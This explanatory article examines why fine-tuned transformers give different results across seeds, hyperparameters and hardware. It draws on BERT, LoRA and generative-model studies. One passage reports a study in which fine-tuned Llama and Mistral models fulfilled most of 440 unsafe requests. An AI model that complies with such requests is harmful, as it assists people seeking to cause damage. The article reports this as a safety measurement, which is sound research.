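# Reproducibility in fine-tuning transformers: single runs, fixed seeds and untuned hyperparameters

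## What a fine-tuning run is and what can vary in it

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word), and updates those vectors layer by layer. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on data for a particular task or behaviour, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. It takes far less computation than pretraining, so research groups with modest computers can do it. Much published work compares ways of fine-tuning or examines the resulting models.

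A run is one complete training of a model from a given starting point, with one random seed and one set of hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses before training). Many researchers do one run per method and publish its score. That score is reproducible if repeating the fine-tuning would produce it again. Both chance and the researcher's choices can change the score, at several different points in fine-tuning.

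### One run, step by step

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a 340-million-parameter transformer, on four classification tasks with the settings that were standard at the time. In one of the tasks, RTE, the model has to predict whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and 277 validation examples.

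The run starts from the pretrained weights. Pretrained BERT has no output for "entails" or "does not entail", so the researcher adds an output layer with two units, one per answer. The software sets this layer's 2,048 weights to random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. These weights make up 0.0006% of the model's parameters, and every other weight starts at the same value in every run.

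The program then shuffles the training examples and splits them into batches of 16. For each batch it computes the model's predictions and a loss, a number that grows with the errors, and moves all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss. One pass through the data is an epoch. On RTE, an epoch takes about 156 updates, and the usual three epochs take about 470. Each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the same examples in another order lead to a different final model. During training the program also sets a random tenth of the activations in certain layers to zero. This technique, called dropout, discourages the model from relying on any single unit.

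The learning rate sets the size of each update and usually follows a schedule. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa with a rate that rose over the first 6% of the updates and then fell linearly.

At the end of each epoch, or more often, the program scores the model on validation data, which it does not use for training. In the standard procedure, the practitioner trains one or more models, keeps the checkpoint (the saved weights) with the best validation score, and only then scores that checkpoint on the test data. Researchers sometimes use the validation data for both steps. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reported the best validation score from each run. Choosing and evaluating a checkpoint on the same examples tends to raise its score slightly.

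The random choices in a run come from a pseudorandom generator, which computes a long, fully determined sequence of numbers from a starting value called the random seed. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, list shuffling, weight initialisation, dropout and splitting a dataset into training and test parts among the generator's uses. The same seed in the same software gives the same draws in the same order, although the hardware can still introduce differences. A seed is much smaller than the generator's full internal state, which for the Mersenne Twister, a common generator, takes at least 624 integers and an index to write down. Libraries can also turn a seed into numbers in different ways, so seed 42 in one library may not give the same numbers as seed 42 in another.

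The seed and the hyperparameters mostly affect the same steps. In these steps, the program makes a random draw of the kind the hyperparameters specify, and the seed determines the result.

| Step | What the hyperparameters fix | What the seed fixes |
|---|---|---|
| New output layer | The distribution of the starting weights | The 2,048 values |
| Batches | Batch size, number of epochs | The order of the examples in each epoch |
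| Dropout | The rate, here 0.1 | Which activations go to zero at each update |
| Weight updates | Optimizer, learning rate, schedule, weight decay | Nothing directly |

Researchers have generally used one seed to control both the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training data. Dodge and colleagues gave each its own seed and ran all 625 combinations of 25 initializations and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets. They also remark that both choices can be treated as hyperparameters, and a researcher who tries twenty seeds and keeps the best one is in effect tuning the seed.

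### The same run with LoRA

The BERT run above updates all 340 million weights. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to fine-tune: it freezes the pretrained weights and trains two small matrices next to each weight matrix that the researcher chooses to adapt. If $W_0$ is a frozen matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $x$ is the input to it, the layer now computes

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

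where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The rank $r$ is small, often 8 or less. In one GPT-3 experiment Hu and colleagues trained 4.7 million parameters in place of 175 billion.

They filled $A$ with random Gaussian values and $B$ with zeros, so the product $BA$ is zero and training starts exactly at the pretrained model. *LoRA-DA* (2025) describes a slightly different initialisation as typical, in which one matrix is drawn from a uniform distribution whose width depends on the size of the layer (Kaiming initialisation) and the other is again filled with zeros. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains that the two matrices cannot both start at zero, because the gradients would then stay at zero and the adapter would never learn anything.

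If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole weight matrix, then, up to the constant, the gradient for $B$ is $GA^\top$ and the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$. At the first update $B$ is zero, so only $B$ changes, and the adapter's output then depends on an input $x$ only through the $r$ numbers in $Ax$. The seed sets the random starting values of $A$, so it determines which few input directions the adapter can use at first. Later updates change $A$ as well. In a variant called LoRA-FA, which *LoRA-DA* also describes, $A$ keeps its starting values, so the restriction lasts for the whole run.

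A LoRA run that trains a model to generate text needs no new output layer. The seed sets the initial values of $A$ for each adapted weight matrix, the data order, and dropout if the researcher uses it. The rank, $\alpha$ and the choice of matrices to adapt are additional hyperparameters, as is the choice of whether $A$ or $B$ starts at random. A run with a random $B$ and a zero $A$ would also begin at the pretrained model, but *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* reports fundamentally different training dynamics for the two schemes in wide models.

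A fine-tuning run can also start from a checkpoint produced by earlier fine-tuning. For RTE and two other small tasks, Hu and colleagues started LoRA from their best checkpoint on MNLI, a larger inference task, and reported the median over five seeds. The five runs presumably shared that checkpoint, and if so, the spread between them doesn't reflect any luck involved in producing it.

### Three practices in one table

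Suppose a paper proposes method B and compares it with an older method A. The numbers are invented.

| Method | Runs | Seed | Learning rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 42 | 0.00002, from an earlier paper | 84.1% |
| B | 1 | 42 | Best of 12 on validation data | 84.9% |

The paper concludes that method B is better by 0.8 points.

The researcher ran each method once (single-run reporting) and used seed 42 for both runs without trying another (fixing the seed). Method A is an untuned baseline because the researcher inherited its learning rate and never searched for a better one. The tuning budget, the number of settings tried before reporting a score, was 12 for method B and 1 for method A.

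Method B may really be the better method. Or the seed may have favoured it, or the settings may have. To see how these mix, let $\mu^*$ be the score that a method reaches at its best settings, averaged over seeds. Let $d$ be the points it loses by running at the settings actually used, and $\varepsilon$ the luck of its one seed. A single score is $\mu^* - d + \varepsilon$, and the gap in the table is

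$$0.8 = (\mu^*_B - \mu^*_A) + (d_A - d_B) + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

The paper's claim is about the first bracket, but the experiment measured only the sum. If the inherited learning rate lowers method A's score by half a point more than method B's own settings lower method B's, and the seed favours method B by 0.3 points, two equally good methods would produce this table. Giving both methods seed 42 does not make the last bracket zero, because the same random numbers feed into two different training procedures. The seed alone might explain the 0.8-point gap, since Dodge and colleagues found far bigger differences on small datasets between BERT runs that shared every hyperparameter.

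The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty, called test-sampling error. On a test set of 1,000 questions, a gap of 0.8 points is a net difference of eight correct answers, and another 1,000 questions might have given a different gap. Extra runs on the same questions don't remove this error.

Published comparisons often mix good and bad practice. For LoRA on RoBERTa, Hu and colleagues searched over learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but took several of the competing scores from earlier papers. For GPT-3, they tuned the learning rate for every method.

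### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

Someone who doubts the 0.8-point difference can check it in three ways. Repeatability means the same code gives the same result, for example when the researcher reruns method B with seed 42 and gets 84.9% again. Reproducibility means another team obtains the result, normally with the original code and data. Replicability means the finding holds on new runs or new data, for example when method B still scores higher with ten fresh seeds or on a different dataset.

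A fixed seed helps with the first two. Bertrand and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose runs reach 91% to 94% test accuracy, except for one at 74%. If the researcher can repeat the bad run exactly, they can find the cause by changing the shuffle, the initial weights and the dropout one at a time. But a repeatable result can still be an accident of the seed, and rerunning it with the same seed won't reveal that.

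Authors define reproducibility and replicability differently, so a reader has to check which definitions a paper uses. According to *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) defines reproducibility as a different team obtaining the result with the same experimental setup, and replicability as a different team obtaining it with a different setup. *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) reports that the US National Academies distinguish the two by data. Under their definitions, reproducibility uses the original data and code, while replicability involves collecting new data. The most obvious check for fine-tuning, in which the original team runs ten new seeds on the old dataset, does not fit well into either scheme.

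The terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" are even harder to interpret in older papers, because the ACM used to define them the other way round. It swapped them to match the usage of other sciences, as *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) recounts. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes Drummond's claim that "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them", which is nearly the reverse of the ACM's current wording. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) also finds authors using the same terms for different concepts.

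*A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* notes that metrology, the science of measurement, defines repeatability and reproducibility as the precision of a measurement under the same conditions and under varied conditions, respectively. This suits fine-tuning fairly well. On this view, the 84.9% is one reading, and the table lacks the spread of the readings.

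### Interpretability methods

Researchers also use interpretability methods to explain a fine-tuned model's output or internal workings. The results can vary because another fine-tuning run would have produced a different model, and because the method itself may have random steps and settings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes stability across seeds, hyperparameters and rewordings of the input among its five dimensions for judging such methods.

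The simplest methods concern the input. A transformer's attention heads pass information between tokens, and for each token a head computes a set of weights, summing to one, over the tokens it draws on. These weights are easy to plot, and researchers have read them as a measure of which words mattered, though others have disputed this since 2019. Feature attribution instead gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Saliency maps use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and SHAP and LIME are other common techniques. Attribution methods can explain the same prediction quite differently.

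Circuit discovery is the search for a circuit, a small subgraph of the model's components, such as attention heads and the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a given behaviour. To test a component, researchers replace its activations with reference values, for instance from a different input, and measure how much the behaviour changes. Some researchers look for one circuit that accounts for a capability, such as comparing two numbers, across a set of prompts, and others trace the computation behind a single answer.

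A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations into parts that people may find easier to interpret. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a longer vector $z$ with few non-zero entries, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

where $D$ is the decoder that does the reconstruction and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours small, sparse values of $z$. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to one feature in a large dictionary, and researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The dictionary comes out of a training run with a random initialisation, a data order and hyperparameters of its own, and a different seed can yield a substantially different set of features for the same model.

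## How much the seed changes a fine-tuned model

Seed variance is the spread of results over runs that differ only in their seed. It determines whether the seed alone could explain a gap like the 0.8 points between methods A and B. Several groups measured it in detail in 2019 and 2020, when BERT was the standard model to fine-tune. On small datasets, it was larger than many of the differences that papers were reporting.

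### 2,100 runs of BERT

Dodge and colleagues used four tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding. RTE is the entailment task. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing; in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatical; and in SST, whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The researchers ran every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders on each of the three small datasets, RTE, MRPC and CoLA. They used 15 of each on SST, which is much larger, for a total of 2,100 runs across the four tasks.

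| Task | Training examples | Validation examples | Standard deviation, all runs | Same initialization, different data orders | Same data order, different initializations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 409 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 277 | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 1,043 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST | 67,000 | 873 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

A perfect score is 1 on every task, so 0.069 on RTE means 6.9 points of accuracy. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing.

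Fixing one of the two seeds barely reduces the spread in scores. On RTE, the standard deviation is still 0.066 across data orders when the initialization is held constant, and 0.067 across initializations when the data order is held constant. Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two sources contribute about equally. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances, which can be added and subtracted. By this calculation, differences between the average scores of the 25 initializations account for at most about a tenth of the total variance on RTE, and differences between the data orders account for less. Most of the variance comes from the pairing of initialization and data order, since an initialization that works with one data order can fail with another.

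They nevertheless found that some seeds did better than others. Initialization 12 came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. They also compared the best and worst seeds on each task, separately for initializations and data orders, and all eight differences were statistically significant. But they picked the two extremes after seeing the results, and 25 seeds form 300 possible pairs, which makes a significant difference easier to find. After multiplying each p-value by the number of pairs, only two of the eight stay below 0.05 (initializations on MRPC and data orders on SST).

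A standard deviation also hides the shape of these results. On the small datasets, some of the runs diverged and ended up scoring about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. The scores therefore fall into two clusters. If a share $p$ of the runs fails with score $f$ and the rest succeed with score $g$, the split alone produces a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g-f)$$

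On RTE, always giving the more common answer scores 53%. If a fifth of the runs failed and scored 53% while the rest scored exactly 70%, the standard deviation would be 6.8 points, close to the 6.9 that Dodge and colleagues measured. The one-fifth is hypothetical, but the example shows that a few failed runs can account for almost all of the variance between seeds, even when the successful runs have similar scores.

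### The best run out of 625

The highest RTE score in the grid was 77.3%. Two earlier papers had published 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model and set-up, so changing the seed seemed to raise the score by about seven points, more than many new methods do. Dodge and colleagues took this as a warning against comparing models by their reported scores alone.

In answers, 77.3% is 214 correct out of 277, against 194 and 195 for the earlier results. With so few questions the test-sampling error is large. For a model that gets about 72% right, it is

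$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{277}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

The 77.3% is also the maximum of at least 625 scores. The highest of several hundred draws from a normal distribution is on average about three standard deviations above the mean. Suppose that 500 runs succeeded, and that their scores on the validation questions averaged 70% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The best run would score about 77%, even if all 500 models did equally well on new data. Dodge and colleagues scored each run 30 or more times during training, so the maximum may be over many more than 625 scores. Some of the seven points may be real, but we can't tell how many from the validation score.

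Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, asked whether a lucky seed stays lucky on new data. He separated the spread between runs into two parts: real differences in how well the models would do on unlimited data from the same source, and luck on the particular test questions. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get question $i$ wrong, and each run's errors are independent of one another, then luck alone gives the score on $n$ questions a variance of

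$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

Variation beyond this amount suggests real differences in quality. Jordan first tested the formula on small image classifiers, using 60,000 training runs. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the luckiest run passed 95%. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points and he measured 0.149, so the seed had almost no effect on real quality. When he split the test set in half, the best quarter of the runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

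How much of the variation between fine-tuning runs reflects real differences between the models depends on the size of BERT. Over 1,000 runs on MRPC, BERT-large had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, and Jordan estimates that real differences alone would give 2.08. For BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves about 0.8 points in both cases, which comes from chance in how a model does on the particular validation questions. Running BERT-large many times and keeping the best checkpoint therefore usually gives a better model, if only because it weeds out failed runs. With BERT-base, the same procedure mostly fits the validation questions. The distinction matters less when comparing two methods by one run each, since both sources of variation affect the score.

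Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, simulated this kind of selection. They split the original validation data of each small task in half and trained 50 models. They then repeatedly picked a random subset of the models, chose the one that scored best on one half and tested it on the other. Larger subsets always raised the expected validation score, but after a point the expected test score fell, and they recommend 5 or 10 runs. The fall is a little odd, because choosing models based on noise should make the test score level off. With only 50 models, the same few win repeatedly when the subsets are large, so the fall may be peculiar to those models.

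### Why runs fail

In 2020 researchers commonly attributed the failed runs to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on the new task destroys what the model learned in pretraining, or to datasets that were too small. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*.

To look for forgetting, Mosbach and colleagues took three failed and three successful RTE runs of BERT-large and measured how well each model could still predict masked words, its pretraining task. The failed models had got worse at it. But putting the pretrained weights back into the top 10 or so of the 24 layers often restored the ability, and the successful models had lost some of it in the same layers. The failed models had also never learned RTE, since their training loss stayed near $\ln 2$, the value for guessing between two answers. Learning RTE therefore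 could not have overwritten their pretrained knowledge, so Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the failure to train came first and caused the forgetting.

To test the effect of dataset size, they cut MRPC, CoLA and QNLI (a larger GLUE task) down to 1,000 training examples and ran 25 seeds on each. Training for the usual three epochs produced many more failures. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have needed, nearly all of the extra spread disappeared. No run failed on MRPC or QNLI, and one failed on CoLA. Average scores still dropped, as expected with less data. The small datasets had been unstable because they get fewer updates in three epochs.

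They then compared the gradients in a failed run and a successful one. In the successful run, the gradients in the lower layers were small for about 70 updates and then grew. In the failed run, they stayed tiny and were almost a hundred times smaller by the end. Only the top layers received sizeable gradients, so most of the network had stopped learning.

The optimizer seems to have started the trouble. Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and another, $v_t$, of the squared gradient. It moves each weight by the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Both averages start at zero, so in the first updates they are too small, and the ratio comes out too large. Standard Adam includes a bias correction, which amounts to multiplying the learning rate at update $t$ by

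$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}}{1-\beta_1^t}$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, usually 0.9 and 0.999, set how slowly the averages change. The code that came with BERT left this factor out. According to Zhang and colleagues, the omission then spread to several widely used software libraries and from there into a good deal of research, including the study by Dodge and colleagues.

The formula gives a factor of 0.15 at the tenth update, so leaving it out makes the step about 6.5 times too large. The usual schedule raises the learning rate slowly over the first tenth of training, which makes the earliest updates smaller. But a three-epoch RTE run has only about 470 updates, so the learning rate peaks at around update 47, when the steps are still 4.6 times too large. They are still 1.6 times too large at the last update. MNLI is much larger, so most of the training happens after the factor has come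 close to 1. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why fine-tuning on MNLI is fairly stable, which was already known.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 50 seeds, with and without Adam's bias correction. Without it, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55%, close to guessing. The correction made scores vary much less between seeds on all four small datasets. Zhang and colleagues also recommend training longer, as do Mosbach and colleagues, who went from 3 epochs to 20. Zhang and colleagues instead searched for a good number of updates on each dataset.

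| Recipe for BERT-large | Seeds | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues: no correction, 3 epochs | 25 | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Mosbach and colleagues: correction, 20 epochs | 25 | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues: correction, 3 epochs | 20 | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 90.8 ± 1.3 | 63.0 ± 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues: correction, longer training | 20 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 90.5 ± 1.5 | 62.4 ± 1.7 |

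Each cell gives the mean and standard deviation over seeds, in points. Mosbach and colleagues' remedy cut the standard deviation by a factor of 14 on CoLA and 5 on MRPC. On RTE the standard deviation fell only from 4.5 to 2.7, but the 4.5 is misleadingly low. The untreated runs averaged 50.9%, below the 53% a model gets by always giving the more common answer, so most of them must have failed, and failed runs have similar scores.

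Some seed variance remained after the fix. Mosbach and colleagues found that RTE models with almost the same training loss, close to zero, still differed noticeably in validation accuracy, which they attributed to differences in how well the models generalise. Jordan's analysis suggests that chance could also explain the spread, since 2.7 points is about the most that luck on 278 questions could produce. In either case, a 0.8-point difference between two single runs on RTE would be meaningless even with the better recipe.

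Zhang and colleagues also used the corrected optimizer to retest several techniques that earlier papers had proposed for stabilising BERT, including Mixout, which randomly resets weights to their pretrained values during training. Most of these techniques helped less than originally reported, and some no longer beat ordinary fine-tuning, but training first on a larger related task still gave consistent gains. The other techniques had probably been compensating, at least in part, for the optimizer's missing correction.

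### Equal scores from different models

Similar scores do not guarantee that two runs have learned the same thing. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base 100 times on MNLI, varying only the output layer's initial weights and the data order. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI validation set.

They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence built from the same words. It fails on a pair like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where subject and object swap places, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the wider category of pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

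Depending on the seed, a researcher who fine-tuned BERT once could have gotten the zero and reported that the model ignores word order, or gotten the 66% and reported that it has some grasp of syntax. The model's MNLI score would have been normal in either case. Performance was reasonably consistent on the five other categories of HANS, though. No model got more than 4% on misleading passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers", paired with "The senators helped the managers", so a claim that BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI fails on these passives would have held for every seed.

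McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that are equally good for MNLI, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the models that did well on the word-overlap pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins (regions of low loss with a barrier between them), so the seed had led the runs to different solutions.

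Runs with similar overall scores can also give different answers to individual ordinary test questions. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' models gave different labels to 6.9% of the MNLI validation examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured this disagreement on 13 tasks from GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a transformer similar to BERT, with five seeds per task and computed how often each pair of runs gave the same answer.

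BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, is a clear example. Accuracy averaged 85.05% with a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs disagreed on 5.2% of the questions on average. Each question has two possible answers, so one run must be right whenever two disagree. Accuracy varied little because each run was right in about half of the disagreements. These disagreements hardly matter when comparing average accuracy, but they matter a good deal to someone who explains why a model got a particular question wrong or uses the model to decide individual cases.

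The same study shows that failed runs still occurred in 2025. On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. Zhou and colleagues do not report the individual runs, but two at about 47% and three at about 84% would produce these figures, and 47% is the score for always choosing the less common answer. On the GLUE version of RTE, their runs averaged 84%. Two other SuperGLUE tasks, COPA and MultiRC, had standard deviations above 12 points, although MultiRC has a fairly large training set. Across all the tasks, training-set size correlated only weakly with the spread (−0.25), which fits Mosbach and colleagues' finding that size is not the direct cause. None of the five seeds Zhou and colleagues tested, including the popular 42, did well on every task.

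### Seeds in generative language models

Most fine-tuning research is now on models that generate text, often adapted with LoRA. Repeated runs are rarer for these models because each run takes more compute. A few recent studies have still varied the seed, and they measured behaviour as well as accuracy.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of harmless instructions and answers. They used LoRA with five seeds for each model and dataset pair and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and had another language model judge whether it complied. A checkpoint's harmfulness score is the share of requests it fulfilled.

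Llama after four epochs on one of the datasets scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests. This was the widest gap among many combinations of model, dataset, epoch and sampling setting, so the typical gap was smaller. It probably also includes a second source of chance, because Fraser and colleagues describe it while discussing tests in which the models chose their words partly at random. When they repeated such a test on the same fine-tuned model, the score also changed.

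The study's main finding does not depend on the seed, because fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. But the seed might fully explain a smaller difference, such as a five-point improvement from a single run of a proposed safer fine-tuning method. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama was more harmful on average when it sampled its words more randomly, but the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have suggested the opposite.

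Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked where language models get human-like cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with three seeds each and measured 32 biases. The bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than measures of factual knowledge did. They also swapped the two models' instruction datasets and fine-tuned again with three seeds. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Because the comparison used several seeds and many biases, a single unusual run is unlikely to explain this result.

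Their causal argument assumes that training randomness changes how a bias shows in the output but not the model's underlying tendencies. The BERT results give some reason for caution, because the seed determined which of two quite different solutions a run reached. Three seeds per condition are too few to rule out a similar effect on a particular bias.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, a company preprint from August 2026, Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA to teach several models to reason in Greek. These include the largest models in this group of studies. After weeks of comparing training corpora and recipes, they retrained one configuration of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model, changing only the seed.

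| Seed | Mean accuracy | Logic score | No answer in the requested form | Median reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132–152 words over the three runs |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | as above |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | as above |

The best and worst runs differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated the sampling error from their 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points and the training variance at roughly twice that. The comparison is loose because one figure is a range over three runs and the other is a margin of error. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation over seeds, 4.4 points, is about two and a half times as large.

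Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a 95% interval for it of 2.3 to 27.7 points. That interval assumes normally distributed scores, but two of their runs agree closely and the third is far below, which looks more like the occasional failures of BERT than an even scatter. It isn't clear that the low run reasoned worse, because in 41% of cases it failed to give its answer in the requested form, which lowers the score whatever the quality of the reasoning. It would take many more seeds to find out how often such runs occur and whether they are as common in other models.

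Other properties varied little between seeds. All three runs reasoned in Greek nearly all the time, while the original model never did on the same test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point out that this stability is partly due to the measure being at its ceiling. The length of the reasoning has no such ceiling, and it stayed between 132 and 152 words, compared with about 1,000 for the original model. Any one of the runs would have been enough to show changes this large.

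### Where seed variance is small

Whether the seed matters more than the choice of test questions depends heavily on the setting. The table below compares the two, in points. The test-sampling errors are calculated from the number of questions and the approximate accuracy, except for the Greek study, where the figure is half the published margin. For MNLI, the seed figure is estimated from the range over 100 runs.

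| Setting | Runs | Standard deviation over seeds | Test-sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base on MNLI | 100 | about 0.2 | 0.4 |
| BERT-large on SST | 225 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| BERT-large on RTE, corrected and trained longer | 25 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| BERT-large on RTE, original recipe | 625 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| Qwen with LoRA, Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 | 1.7 |

The spread is small when a model is trained with many updates on a large dataset and tested on questions from the same source. MNLI and SST fit this description, as do the large GLUE tasks QQP and QNLI, where Zhou and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.16 points. A smaller model can also help. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in BERT-base, even on the datasets where BERT-large often failed. The spread can still be large on a different kind of test, as it was for the 100 MNLI models on HANS.

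In these stable settings, the choice of test sentences adds more uncertainty than the choice of seed. A gap of 0.8 points on SST is nearly three times the standard deviation over seeds, so it would probably reappear in a second pair of runs. But the gap is only seven sentences out of 873, which is about the size of the test-sampling error, and more runs don't reduce that error.

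## What fixing the seed secures and what it does not

Researchers often say they fixed the random seed for reproducibility. A fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable as long as the software stays the same. It may not make the trained model repeatable, and it doesn't show how the method would perform with another seed.

### Uses of a fixed seed

The clearest use is debugging a stray run, like the one at 74% in Bertrand and colleagues' example.

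A fixed seed also lets a researcher keep one part of an experiment constant while varying another. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry that used LoRA, tested whether more training data helped. It used a single shuffle with seed 42 to define training subsets of 2,000 to 3,000 items. Changing the training seed altered LoRA's starting values, the data order and the dropout, but not the items in each subset.

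To make each run reproducible on its own, the program has to set the seed at the start of that run. If a notebook sets the seed only once and then fine-tunes three models in a row, the third model's data order depends on how many random numbers the first two runs used, so training that model alone gives a different result. The software described in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) avoids this by reseeding at the start of every fine-tuning run. Even so, the manual guarantees only that the same seeds will reproduce the training texts and data splits, and warns that the trained weights may differ.

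### Why the same seed can give a different model

One possible reason is that the random numbers have changed. Bertrand and colleagues seeded several Python libraries with 42 and drew a number between 0 and 1 from each. Python's built-in module gave 0.639, the older interface of the numerical library NumPy gave 0.375, NumPy's newer interface gave 0.542, and PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, gave 0.882. All four used the same algorithm, the Mersenne Twister. A researcher who moves old code to NumPy's newer interface therefore gets different draws from the same seed. PyTorch also uses different generators on the main processor and on graphics processors (GPUs), so moving a random draw between them changes it too.

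The other reason is arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in fine-tuning, the next number above 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 has the same result. Adding the two ones first gives a different answer:

$$(256+1)+1=256 \qquad\qquad 256+(1+1)=258$$

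The same thing happens in 32-bit arithmetic, with much smaller errors. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, where the order of addition changes the last bits of the sum.

Fine-tuning involves many long sums, and a GPU splits each one among groups of threads that work in parallel. In some kernels (the small programs that run on a GPU), each group adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, in an order the seed does not affect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the groups become ready at different moments each time, even on the same GPU with the same input, so the order is effectively random.

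Other kernels always add in the same order for a given input size, but use a different order when the size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes the effect on a server that processes several users' requests together, where the same request can produce slightly different numbers depending on what else is in the batch. Researchers normally keep the batch size constant in fine-tuning, but splitting a batch of 16 across two GPUs, or processing it four examples at a time to save memory, can change the order of addition in the same way. The type of GPU also matters, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

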